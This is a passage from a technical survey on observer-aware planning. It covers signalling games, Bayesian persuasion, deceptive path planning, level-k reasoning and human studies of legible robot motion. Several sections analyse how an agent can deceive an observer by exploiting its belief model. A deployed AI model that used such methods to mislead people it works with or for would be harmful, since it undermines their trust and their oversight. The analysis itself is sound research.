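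These restrictions rule out no equilibrium in the two-goal example. In every equilibrium in the table, both types take both steps some of the time, so no action is unexpected and the restrictions don't apply. The pooling equilibrium in which both types always step toward X does have an unexpected action, a step toward Y, but it also survives. In that equilibrium, the observer's belief in X stays at ½ after a step toward X and must be exactly 1/6 after a step toward Y. If the latter belief were lower, an agent bound for X would step toward Y, and if it were higher, an agent bound for Y would. Each type would therefore gain at beliefs where the other would not, so D1 cannot rule out either type. D1 works in the job market because every worker wants the employer to believe the same thing, whereas here each type wants the observer to mistake it for the other.

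Another approach assumes that the receiver sees actions with some noise, so that no observation is impossible. The noisy-rational observer has the same advantage because it rules out no action. However, it attributes the noise to the agent's mistakes, and a strategic agent may deliberately choose an action that looks like a mistake.

Wolitzky also describes a model by Denti in which the receiver must pay to look. In the breakfast game, having everyone drink beer is then no longer an equilibrium. If everyone has beer, the receiver learns nothing by looking and so won't pay to do it, and if nobody looks, the weak types go back to quiche. The observer in an OAMDP watches every step, however little it could learn, whereas a real pedestrian may start to ignore a signal that every car gives.

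### Beliefs that must average out

Suppose that both types in the two-goal example step toward X. The noisy-rational observer with β = 1 raises its belief in X from 0.5 to 0.731, although the step has revealed nothing. An observer who knew the agents' strategies would stay at 0.5. More generally, if beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the average posterior equals the prior:

Σₐ Pr(a) b(θ | a) = b₀(θ)

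The average is over all types and all their moves. An agent that is known to go straight to X raises the observer's belief in X, but agents bound for Y lower it by as much. The noisy-rational observer also satisfies the equation under its own assumptions, because it expects steps toward X and toward Y equally often, and 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.5. Its average belief differs from the prior only when the agents behave differently from what it expects.

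This property limits the average reward that any group of agents can get from a correct observer's beliefs. If each robot's belief reward is the probability the observer assigns to it being capable, the average belief reward always equals the share of robots that are capable. Signalling can shift belief reward from incapable robots to capable ones, but any other reward the robots give up to signal lowers their average total reward.

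Deception also has a limit. With two equally likely goals, agents can keep a correct observer in doubt and sometimes mislead it, but they cannot push its average belief in the true goal below ½. If a move leaves the observer with belief p in X, then X is the goal with probability p, so the observer's average belief in the true goal is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least ½. In the symmetric equilibrium it is 5/9, or about 0.56. The fixed observer with β = 1, against agents that always step the wrong way, assigns the true goal a probability of only 0.27. Much of the success of simulation in an OAMDP comes from the assumption that the observer does not know how often agents simulate.

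In economics, Bayesian persuasion is the study of the best a sender can do within this limit. The sender publicly commits to a rule for revealing information before learning the information, and the receiver knows the rule and updates correctly. Suppose 20% of robots can handle the awkward block, and an observer lets a robot try only if the observer is at least 50% sure that the robot is capable. The designer could announce a test that every capable robot passes and that a quarter of incapable robots also pass. Then 40% of robots pass, and half of those are capable, so the observer lets every robot that passes try. No test can lead the observer to let more robots try, because if the observer were at least 50% sure about more than 40% of robots, its average belief would exceed 20%, the actual share of capable robots.

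The agent also benefits from commitment in the two-goal example. If it could announce its probabilities and keep to them, it would step toward its goal with probability 7/12 instead of 2/3, and its average payoff would be about 0.04 instead of 0. At that probability the direct step is worth 0.25 and the wrong one −0.25, so without the commitment the agent would always take the direct step and the observer would no longer be unsure. An OAMDP agent needs no commitment, because its real policy doesn't affect how its observer forms beliefs.

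The averaging property also depends on the sender and the receiver having the same prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study persuasion when their priors differ. Suppose the designer knows that 90% of robots are capable, but the observer initially thinks a robot has a 50% chance of being capable. The designer can expect a perfectly accurate test to raise the observer's belief to 90% on average. An OAMDP also allows the designer and the observer to have different priors.

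### When messages cost nothing

Unlike education, cheap talk affects the sender's payoff only through the receiver's response. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, because the sender then has no reason to make its messages informative.

If the agent in the two-goal example wants to mislead and can send messages with no direct effect on its reward, then in every equilibrium all the messages in use lead to the same belief. Suppose instead that one message led to a higher belief in X than another. Every agent bound for Y would send the first, and every agent bound for X would send the second. An observer who updates correctly would then be certain of Y after the first message, which contradicts the assumption. The communicative OAMDP of Miura and Zilberstein avoids this result only because its observer's noise model is fixed.

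If the agent wants to be understood, there is also an equilibrium in which each type of agent states its goal and the observer believes it. A fixed interpretation of messages is much easier to justify in this case, because the agent has no reason to exploit it.

When agents communicate by moving, there can be more than one equilibrium even if they want to be understood. Suppose an agent's reward is 3 times the observer's belief in its true goal, minus the cost of the step, which is 1 for going straight and 2 for going the wrong way. If both types go straight, the observer is certain of the goal and each agent gets 2. If both types go the wrong way and the observer knows this convention, it is equally certain and each agent gets 1. This is also an equilibrium, because an agent that went straight instead would be mistaken for the other type and get −1. The noisy-rational observer is useful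 here for choosing between the equilibria, since it assumes that people initially read a movement toward a place as a sign of going there. However, it underestimates how much a straight step reveals, because an observer who could count on the agent to go straight would be certain of the goal.

### Games over many steps

The signalling game has only one signal, whereas a moving agent can reveal its goal gradually. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) solve a dynamic game of this kind in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*. An Attacker moves along a network toward one of two goals, and only it knows which. After each move, a Defender permanently assigns the resources for that move to one goal. The Attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives, and the Defender wants as many as possible.

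Rostobaya and colleagues criticise earlier work on deceptive paths for what they call "one-sided optimization", in which the deceiver knows how the observer draws its conclusions. They also object that such work usually scores the observer's beliefs without accounting for how those beliefs affect the observer's actions, which leaves the right amount of deception unclear. In their game that amount depends on the resources, whereas the designer of an OAMDP has to set it through the weight on the belief reward. Fixed observers are still in use. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), for example, the observer expects the agent to follow a roughly optimal path to its goal, and a parameter sets how much inefficiency it expects.

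In equilibrium, the Defender protects the more likely goal with a probability equal to the Attacker's new progress divided by the length of the last move. New progress is how much closer that move brought the Attacker to the goal than it had ever been. For example, if a move of length 2 brings the Attacker 0.5 closer than ever before, the probability is 0.25. On any path that ends at the more likely goal, the new progress adds up to the initial distance. An Attacker bound for that goal therefore faces the same expected resources on every such path, however deceptive, and is willing to randomise.

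The Attacker's randomising must in turn make the Defender's strategy a best response. Suppose the more likely goal has a prior of 0.6. An Attacker bound for the other goal follows a single path. An Attacker bound for the more likely goal starts on the same path and leaves it early with probability 1/3, and otherwise later. If the Defender sees the Attacker stay on the path at the first branch, the two goals have weights of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and 0.4, so the Defender believes they are equally likely. Protecting either goal is then equally good, so the Defender is willing to randomise.

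Rostobaya and colleagues compare the equilibrium Defender with one that uses a fixed observer model like Dragan and Srinivasa's and always protects the goal it thinks more likely. In one 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, against the same Attacker, the equilibrium Defender places 11.4 units on the true goal on average and the fixed-model Defender places 11. The two Defenders differ much more against each type of Attacker. When the Attacker is heading for the more likely goal, the equilibrium Defender places 15 units on it and the fixed-model Defender only 8.3, but the fixed-model Defender does much better against the other type. On maps without obstacles, the two Defenders do equally well.

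A fixed model may therefore be an acceptable approximation for some maps, but the Attacker in this test cannot adapt to it. The equilibrium Defender averages at least 11.4 whatever the Attacker does, whereas a Defender that uses the fixed model might average less than 11 against an Attacker that knew the model.

On random 20-by-20 maps, Rostobaya and colleagues also tested two one-sided kinds of deception against the equilibrium Defender. Exaggeration overstates movement toward the wrong goal, and ambiguity keeps both goals plausible. Both did worse than the equilibrium strategy, but ambiguity did better than exaggeration. This fits the limit on average beliefs, which makes it easier to keep the Defender unsure than to convince it of the wrong goal.

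The solution relies on several features of the game. Only one player has a hidden type, both players can work out the Defender's belief from what they see, the Defender cannot affect where the Attacker goes, there are two goals, and moves are deterministic. Standard methods for dynamic Bayesian games work forward and backward through the possible histories and beliefs, and Rostobaya and colleagues consider them impractical for large maps. An OAMDP is already hard to solve with the beliefs fixed, and in a game the planner must also find the beliefs.

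Wolitzky describes reputation models as long-run signalling games, usually with patient players and no final round. For example, a central bank may be tougher on inflation today than it would like, to convince the market that it will be tough in the future. Spence left reputation out of his model because he thought most people look for a job too rarely to build one. A robot that passes the same guard every day does have a reputation, and may find the guard harder to mislead each time, like the agent in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

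### When each model fits

The OAMDP is suitable when the observer has no reason to think that the agent is trying to influence it, or will not have time to find out. It is also suitable when the agent's interests agree with the observer's, provided that B describes how real people interpret the agent's behaviour. If people misread a move, a robot designed to be understood should plan for that misreading, not for the beliefs that would be correct in equilibrium.

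A signalling game or a dynamic Bayesian game is more appropriate when the observer understands the agent's incentives and has something to lose. The enemy waiting for the convoy is such an observer, since anyone protecting a VIP has an obvious reason to take a misleading route. If the observer's response matters, the game should include it. If only the observer's opinion matters, as when a robot must not frighten people, a psychological game can keep the belief reward and still require correct beliefs. Persuasion is the right model if the designer can publish the agent's policy and people can check that the agent follows it. Cheap talk is the right model if the agent can only send unverifiable messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

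Different driving problems can call for different models. In the crosswalk problem, a car that has not noticed a pedestrian cannot choose its driving to influence what the pedestrian believes. The pedestrian is therefore right to expect an unaware car to drive as if nobody were watching, and early braking remains good evidence of awareness even after pedestrians learn that aware cars do it on purpose. When a car meets oncoming traffic at an obstacle, however, both a driver who will yield and one who will not can choose how to appear. An insistent driver may exaggerate their determination, and the other driver may know this.

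How strongly braking indicates that a car has seen a pedestrian also depends on how the manufacturer programs the rest of its fleet. If it programs every car to slow down near every crosswalk, whether or not the car has detected anyone, aware and unaware cars will pool, meaning that they send the same signal. A pedestrian who still takes early braking as a sign of awareness may then step out in front of a car that has not seen them.

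## Observers who expect to be influenced

Like the noisy-rational observer, that pedestrian wrongly assumes that the agent does not know anyone is watching, and so takes its behaviour at face value. Miura and Zilberstein point out that most methods for turning a history into a belief make this assumption, which the literature calls the keyhole setting. The assumption fails against an enemy who expects tricks. As in the signalling game, an observer who knows that agents bound for X step toward Y will infer X from a step toward Y.

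Miura and Zilberstein reply that the definition of an OAMDP doesn't require an unsuspecting observer. A designer can choose a B that includes reasoning about the agent's motives, and the planner will account for that observer. This is correct, but the designer still has to work out what a suspicious observer would believe. That depends on how agents behave in front of such an observer, which is what the planner is supposed to compute from B.

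In their French paper, Lepers and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in which each side tries to model the other. They give it as a reason for keeping the unaware-agent assumption, which they also consider realistic in many settings. In their example, the observer supposes that the agent is trying to help it draw the right conclusion, so the circularity can arise without deception.

An equilibrium handles this circularity by requiring behaviour and beliefs to be consistent with each other. The alternative is to stop the reasoning after a fixed number of steps.

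### Agents that model each other

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which an agent has beliefs about the world and about the other agents in it. The paper's example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen for a growl, for a reward of −1, and the growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure the tiger is there, and a second makes it 97% sure.

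Now suppose a second agent is playing at the same doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. If the second agent has just opened a door, what the first agent heard before then is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The first agent should therefore keep track of what the second agent has probably heard and how sure that agent is of the tiger's location. The first agent can also hear the doors creak when they open, though it sometimes mishears.

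In an I-POMDP, the agent has beliefs about interactive states, each combining a state of the world with a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule, such as choosing every action equally often, or it can be intentional, describing the other agent as acting rationally given its beliefs, abilities and preferences. After each step, the agent works out what the other agent probably did, what it probably saw, and how that changed the other agent's beliefs. Agents cannot see or directly alter each other's models. As in an OAMDP, an agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing something the other can observe.

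If each agent models the other's model of itself, their beliefs can be nested endlessly, and no computer can update them exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a finite version. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on.

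Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer this approach to looking for equilibria because a game can have many equilibria, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it expects the others to deviate. The drawback is that an agent of any finite level may fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply. To avoid this, an agent would have to completely model the other agent's model of it. They note that this leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which also rests on self-reference.

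### Five assumptions

Miura and Zilberstein regard the I-POMDP as the most general way to describe observer-aware planning, and prove that it reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The observer is passive: its only action is to do nothing | Any response, such as a pedestrian stepping back or a guard moving to another door |
| The agent knows how the observer perceives and interprets behaviour | Doubt about the observer, such as whether it is suspicious |
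| The observer sees every state and action | Walls, distance and anything else that hides the agent |
| The agent sees every state | An agent that is lost or has unreliable sensors |
| B and R determine the reward | Rewards for anything else about the observer, such as what it intends to do |

Under these assumptions, the agent knows the observer's starting belief, what the observer sees and how the observer updates, so it can always work out the observer's current belief exactly. The I-POMDP agent's probability distribution over possible observers therefore always puts probability 1 on a single observer.

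In the crosswalk model, the pedestrian steps forward with the same probability whatever the car does, so the first assumption holds even though the pedestrian walks. Miura and Zilberstein admit that this is not strictly true of pedestrians, but argue that it is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the other way round. This simplification leaves out one practical benefit of braking early, since a reassured pedestrian may cross sooner and let the car move on. A planner that models responses can also find that a signal is pointless. Miura and Zilberstein cite work by Lo and colleagues in which an agent may choose not to be legible when legibility would not help anyone.

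The first assumption is also why an OAMDP needs a belief reward to stand in for the observer's response. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow rewards to depend on models of other agents, but expect that usually only the physical state will matter.

Lepers and colleagues drop the third assumption in their model of limited sight, but they still assume that the agent knows what the observer has seen. Without that knowledge, the agent would need a probability distribution over the observer's possible beliefs, which would bring back much of the complexity of an I-POMDP.

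Solving a level-l I-POMDP with M models at each level requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Miura and Zilberstein cite a worse estimate for the general case, in which difficulty grows doubly exponentially with problem size. An I-POMDP also needs a transition function for every combination of both agents' actions, which a designer may not have.

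### The two-goal example at higher levels

Miura and Zilberstein (2024) describe their examples in terms of these levels. The planner is a level-2 agent that influences a level-1 observer, who imagines a level-0 agent that doesn't know about the observer. They suggest that the levels could extend to a level-4 agent that influences a level-3 observer who expects a level-2 agent. The designer can continue to any depth, and at each depth the observer's beliefs form an ordinary belief function B, so the planner's problem is still an OAMDP.

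The two-goal example shows what the extra levels do. The agent takes one step, with the same costs and w = 3 as in the signalling game. The level-1 observer is noisy-rational with β = 1. Each higher observer assumes that the agent two levels below the planner always makes its best move. The table gives the results for an agent whose goal is X.

| Observer | Belief in X after a step toward X | Agent | Value of a step toward X | Value of a step toward Y | Best step |
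|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.73 | Level 2 | −0.19 | 0.19 | Y |
| Level 3 | 0 | Level 4 | 2 | −2 | X |
| Level 5 | 1 | Level 6 | −1 | 1 | Y |
| Level 7 | 0 | Level 8 | 2 | −2 | X |

The level-3 observer takes a step toward a goal as evidence against that goal, so the level-4 agent can go straight to its goal and still deceive the observer. The level-5 observer expects this, so the next agent does better by stepping away from its goal again. The best move keeps alternating in this way however many levels are added.

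A legible agent does not have this problem. If its reward is 3 times the observer's belief in its true goal, a level-2 agent whose goal is X goes straight and gets a value of 1.19. The level-3 observer expects this, so it is certain after one step that the goal is X, which raises the value to 2. Every later level gives the same result.

These results depend on the agents never making mistakes. In the next table, agents at every level are instead noisy-rational, and the observer above them knows it. The table gives the probability that an agent steps toward its own goal. This probability is also the next observer's belief that the agent's goal is the one it steps toward.

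| Agent | Deceptive, β = 1 | Deceptive, β = 0.5 | Legible, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Level 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Level 4 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Level 6 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Level 8 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

With β = 1, the deceptive agent still swings back and forth by growing amounts. With β = 0.5, the swings shrink and the probability settles at about 0.57. When agents make more mistakes, the observer learns less from a single step, so each level has less to react to. Whether deeper reasoning reaches a stable answer therefore depends on the amount of noise as well as on whether the two sides' interests conflict.

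### Not knowing the observer's level

A deceptive agent has to reason exactly one step further than its observer, but the second assumption lets the planner treat the observer's level as known. If the planner is wrong about the level, an agent that goes straight instead of stepping the wrong way loses only 0.39 against a level-1 observer, but one that steps the wrong way instead of going straight loses 4 against a level-3 observer. If the agent thinks the observer might be at either level, it should step the wrong way only if it is more than 91% sure that the observer is at level 1.

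The observer's suspicion has the same effect. Suppose the observer thinks that a share d of agents always step the wrong way and that the rest are at level 0. A designer can represent this in Θ by making each type a combination of a goal and a habit. After a step toward X, the observer's belief in X is then 0.73 × (1 − d). The wrong step helps the agent only if this belief is above ⅔, so a d of about 0.09, or roughly one deceiver in eleven agents, is enough to stop deception from helping. The observer does not have to reason through any levels.

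*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) studies lies told to a mixed population of this kind. It starts from D-Day, when the Allies could attack at Calais or Normandy. Both sides knew that Calais was the better place to land if nobody defended it. The Allies put a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, the Germans concentrated their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford treats the fake army as roughly cheap talk, so the Germans' response to it is hard to explain with equilibrium theory.

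Crawford (2019) argues in his later lecture slides, *Deceived while Rational?*, that people who hear a message first try to understand its literal meaning, even when it comes from an enemy, and only then think about the sender's motives. His model therefore begins with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes everything. Most players reason a few steps beyond these two. The remaining players, whom he calls sophisticated, know how common each kind of player is and respond to the mixture.

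If sophisticated players are common, messages make no difference to the outcome, as in ordinary equilibrium theory. If they are rare, a sophisticated sender sends whichever message deceives the most common kind of simple receiver. Crawford adds that a sophisticated receiver may then let itself be "deceived" too, presumably because most senders are simple and the receiver has to act on what is most likely.

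A true message can also deceive. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes the Huarong Road and is caught. Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. Like the level-4 agent in the two-goal example, Kongming does what an honest person would do and relies on his opponent's suspicion.

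Crawford also describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, while the sender did best if the receiver chose a number b higher. When b was 2, receivers should in equilibrium have ignored the message and chosen 3. Instead, senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers believed the messages more than was good for them. Reasoning by levels would produce this pattern. For example, with b = 1, a sender who expects to be believed reports a 2 as a 3, a receiver who expects this subtracts 1, and a sender who expects the subtraction reports the 2 as a 4.

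These results give the unaware-agent assumption some support, since people stay fairly credulous even when they know the sender's interests differ from theirs. But the participants' choices were close to those of levels 1, 2 and 3, so a planner could hardly be 91% sure of meeting a level-1 observer. The experiment also used messages with an obvious literal meaning, which a step toward Y lacks. The level-0 agent gives the step something similar, though, by defining what it would indicate if nobody were watching.

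### Reading between the lines

When both sides want the message to be understood, deeper reasoning can help them. The Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, applies this idea to language. It starts with a literal listener, who believes the literal meaning of the words. A speaker chooses words by considering how this listener would interpret them, and a second, pragmatic listener interprets the words by considering why the speaker chose them. Miura and Zilberstein mention the model as a reason to think that observers may reason recursively, but leave open how much such reasoning contributes in practice.

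Their maze with five goals can illustrate this. Suppose A and D are green circles, B is a blue circle, C is a green square and E is a blue square, and all five are equally likely. A literal listener who hears "green" assigns probability ⅓ to each of A, C and D, and one who hears "square" assigns ½ to each of C and E. An agent bound for C therefore does better with "square". If agents choose between the two true messages in proportion to the belief each would produce in their goal, an agent bound for C says "square" with probability 0.6. An agent bound for E says it with probability only 0.5, because "blue" would work equally well. A listener who works this out raises its belief in C to about 0.55 on hearing "square", although the word fits C and E equally.

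Movements can gain meaning in the same way. In the maze with two goals, the noisy-rational observer takes the first step south as only slight evidence for A. An observer who knew that the agent was trying to be understood could ask why it went south. If an agent bound for B would have signalled differently, that single step might be enough to identify A as the goal, and the agent could then make a shorter detour.

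### Observers who learn

An observer can also become harder to deceive without reasoning about the agent's motives, if it finds out afterwards where each agent went. Suppose an observer in the two-goal example has watched 100 agents, 73 of whom stepped toward their own goals, and uses this share as its belief that the next agent is heading for the goal it steps toward. With w = 3, agents that consider only their own trip will step toward the other goal as long as the share is above ⅔. After ten such trips, the share has fallen to 73 out of 110, or 0.66, and agents no longer benefit from deception. The next agent steps toward its own goal, and the share then stays close to ⅔, which is also the probability in the symmetric equilibrium.

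Learning from a long record settles down, unlike reasoning up the levels, because each new trip changes the average only slightly. If the observer remembered only the latest trip, the best move would flip every time, as in the first table. Game theorists call this use of the long-run average "fictitious play", and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi include it among the simple models that one agent may have of another.

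Cao and colleagues used a more capable learning observer in their experiments, a neural network trained on honest paths before the trips began, so an existing method that keeps several goals plausible did well at first. But that method kept producing much the same path, and the network learned to associate the early part of the path with the true goal. The method that accounted for the network's future learning avoided this by continually varying its paths, which made them slightly longer.

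In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for its most likely goal according to the network. As the network gained experience, the pirates caught the agent more often under every method, but the capture rate rose more slowly for the method that planned for a learning observer.

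## Tests with human observers

The pirates in that test were computer programs, as were most of the observers described so far. An observer-aware plan works on people only if they draw roughly the conclusions that the belief function B predicts, the planned behaviour changes their beliefs in the intended way, and the change helps someone do something, such as pass a robot in a corridor. There is evidence for each of these conditions, but mostly from separate experiments, often with planners much simpler than an OAMDP.

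### How people judge goals from movement

Baker and colleagues tested the noisy-rational observer in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, after reading that the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewer picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to sum to one, averaged them across people, and compared the averages with the model's posteriors for 99 animations.

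In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point along it. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths to a goal and judged which of two new paths the same alien would take from a different start. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and the predictions of four models of the observer.

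| Observer's assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is wherever the latest move points | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model, the closest to an OAMDP with unchanging types, has the lowest correlation in every column. Its error shows in one group of mazes, where the quickest way to goal B was through a gap in a wall. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. If the dot then stepped clearly toward B, they switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability because of the earlier moves.

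The same mazes also count against the rule that uses only the latest move, which does well overall because it agrees with the other models on most paths. When the latest moves fitted A and B equally, people still preferred A if the dot had gone round the wall. So people use the history, as an OAMDP assumes, but recent moves can quickly outweigh it.

In the third experiment, people became more confident that the alien meant to stop somewhere on the way when it made a large detour through the same point from several starting points. Observers may therefore become more likely to mistake a robot's legible detour for an intended stop each time the robot repeats it.

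The best model's best value of β also varied, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. In the two-goal example, β values of 0.5 and 5 would put the observer's belief after one step at 0.62 and 0.99. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assumed a noisier agent in the second experiment partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. A designer who fits β in one setting can't assume that the same value will fit another, even with similar mazes.

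A high correlation also doesn't show that the model's probabilities match people's beliefs. If people's beliefs were always halfway between the model's posterior and equal odds, the correlation would be 1, but a planner that signalled until the model reached 95% confidence would stop before people were that confident. Averaging across people hides individual differences, which matter because a robot usually has to deal with one pedestrian at a time. The aliens also weren't trying to communicate or deceive, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people read behaviour planned for them to see.

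Later studies suggest the fit depends on the situation. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), 47 adults in Japan judged which product an agent was making from the parts it went to. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.765 with the predictions of full inverse planning, and the correlation tended to be lower for more complex tasks. The study deliberately used tasks on which full inverse planning and a simpler model made different predictions, so the tasks may have been harder than usual for either model to fit.

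*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) studied inferences about people who eat together and might share food. Participants read short scenarios and made the usual inferences, such as thinking someone wanted a food more if that person ate it, especially if getting it took more effort. But their inferences about both desires and effort also depended on how close the two people were. An observer model for a household robot may therefore need to include the robot's relationship with the person it is helping, as well as its goals and costs.

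### Guessing a robot's next move

Lepers and colleagues tested an observer-aware policy on people. Twenty participants watched a robot cross seven mazes and guessed each of its moves by pressing an arrow key. The robot then followed its policy regardless of their guess. Each participant went through the mazes three times, once for each of three policies, and the robot changed colour when the policy changed.

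Two of the three policies always took a shortest path. When several moves were equally good, one chose among them at random and the other used a fixed order of preference, such as up before right. The third, the predictable policy, took a slightly longer path if its moves were easier to guess. Lepers and colleagues varied the order of the policies and excluded one participant whose response times were far above average.

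Over the seven mazes, the remaining 19 people made an average of 30.5 wrong guesses with the random policy, 16.4 with the fixed-preference policy and 9.7 with the predictable policy. Their average response times were about 499, 400 and 335 milliseconds. The table gives the average number of wrong guesses in each maze, with the observer model's forecast in brackets.

| Maze | Random | Fixed preference | Predictable |
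|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 (2.9) | 1.1 (2.0) | 1.1 (1.5) |
| 2 | 3.9 (3.3) | 1.0 (2.1) | 1.5 (2.0) |
| 3 | 2.9 (2.9) | 1.0 (2.1) | 1.7 (2.0) |
| 4 | 3.3 (3.1) | 0.9 (2.1) | 0.5 (2.0) |
| 5 | 3.1 (3.3) | 0.6 (2.5) | 1.4 (2.0) |
| 6 | 12.8 (10.5) | 10.1 (10.3) | 2.3 (2.7) |
| 7 | 2.7 (2.6) | 2.5 (2.8) | 1.8 (1.7) |

The human averages add up to 32.1, 17.2 and 10.3, about 5% more than the published totals. Dividing the totals by 20 participants instead of 19 would produce a difference of this size.

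The predictable policy's advantage over the fixed-preference policy comes entirely from Maze 6, where people made 7.8 fewer errors with the predictable policy. In the other six mazes combined, they made slightly more errors with the predictable policy (8.0) than with the fixed-preference policy (7.1). Maze 6 is much larger than the others, and Lepers and colleagues designed it so that knowing the robot's preferences would help as little as possible.

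The observer model does not learn, so it guesses at random between equally good moves no matter how often the robot has made the same choice before. It predicts people's errors fairly well for the random policy, which has no pattern to learn. For the fixed-preference policy, it predicts 10.8 errors in the first five mazes, but people made only 4.6. The robot's order of preference could change from one maze to the next, so people probably learned something more general, such as that the robot keeps going straight until it has to turn.

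This gap also affected the predictable policy, because the planner used the same observer model. In mazes 3 and 5, the planner rated two routes as equally predictable, so the robot might take either. A planner that modelled people as learning the robot's habits could have kept to one kind of route. Lepers and colleagues suggest treating the robot's habit as a hidden type that the observer tries to infer. They also suggest including the robot's direction in its state and making each turn a separate action, so that the shortest plans tend to follow straight lines.

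People also guessed several moves ahead. In corridors, many pressed the next key within 150 milliseconds, too quickly to correct themselves if the robot did something else. After a surprising move, they often guessed the next one wrong too and took longer over the next few cells. The reward for predictability scores each guess separately, so it doesn't account for how a surprise affects later guesses.

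Participants agreed that the random policy was the hardest to anticipate. On a seven-point scale of how easy the robot was to anticipate, the random policy scored 3.75, the fixed-preference policy 4.85 and the predictable policy 5.35. Some participants said the predictable robot's first choice could be surprising.

The experiment supports the claim that planning around an observer can change people's expectations as intended, at least on complicated routes. On simple routes, moving in a consistent way worked about as well and didn't require a model of the observer. Participants only had to guess, so the experiment doesn't show whether better guesses are useful.

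### Behaviour planned to be understood

In legibility experiments, people usually guess the robot's goal instead of its next move. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes the test that Dragan and colleagues used in 2013. People watch the first part of a recording of a robot reaching for an object, guess which object it is reaching for, and rate their confidence. The motion counts as more legible if they guess correctly earlier and with more confidence.

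The 2013 experiments supported the prediction that legible and predictable motion can conflict, and the later tests by Dragan and Srinivasa showed that moderate exaggeration helps. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) covers settings where actions have uncertain outcomes, which are closer to an OAMDP, and reports what it calls initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better.

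Planned behaviour can also convey how one character feels about another. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), viewers watched animations from two planners. An ordinary planner chose actions that suited a character's goals, while an "inverse inverse planner" chose actions that would lead a viewer to infer those goals. When the character was meant to be helping, an average of 73% of viewers said it was helping in the inverse inverse planner's animations, compared with 6% in the ordinary planner's. In the ordinary planner's animations, the characters often never interacted, so viewers thought they were indifferent to each other. An agent whose goal is to help may therefore need to plan for an audience if people are to notice that goal.

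The same study had characters mime the weight of a box, without telling viewers that miming was possible. This makes viewers' beliefs easier to change, but the study doesn't show what a suspicious viewer would conclude. The scores for Yammanuru and colleagues' misleading paths come from a simulated observer, so they measure how well the paths exploit the model, not whether they would fool a person.

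Movement can also be a weak signal compared with words. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to choose what it would do next from six possible answers. The robot gave no signal, moved its body expressively (for example, by leaning into a turn or crouching to let a pedestrian pass), or used lights, speech or a text display.

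| Signal | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

With no signal, people did no better than if they had picked one of the six answers at random. The comparison somewhat disadvantages movement, since no planner had optimised the body signals, and Cohen and colleagues note that video may make text and speech seem more effective than they are. On a real street, a pedestrian might not hear the robot or be able to read its display. Still, the gap is large enough that a designer should consider giving the agent messages as well as movements, as in a communicative OAMDP.

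Body motion made people more accurate but less confident, with average confidence falling from about 4.7 out of 7 with no signal to about 4.2. An ideal Bayesian observer wouldn't respond this way, because on average its confidence in its best guess matches how often that guess is right. An OAMDP uses a single probability, b(θ*), to represent both the observer's accuracy and confidence. A robot that must not alarm people may need to treat being understood and making people feel sure as separate aims.

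### Whether it helps people act

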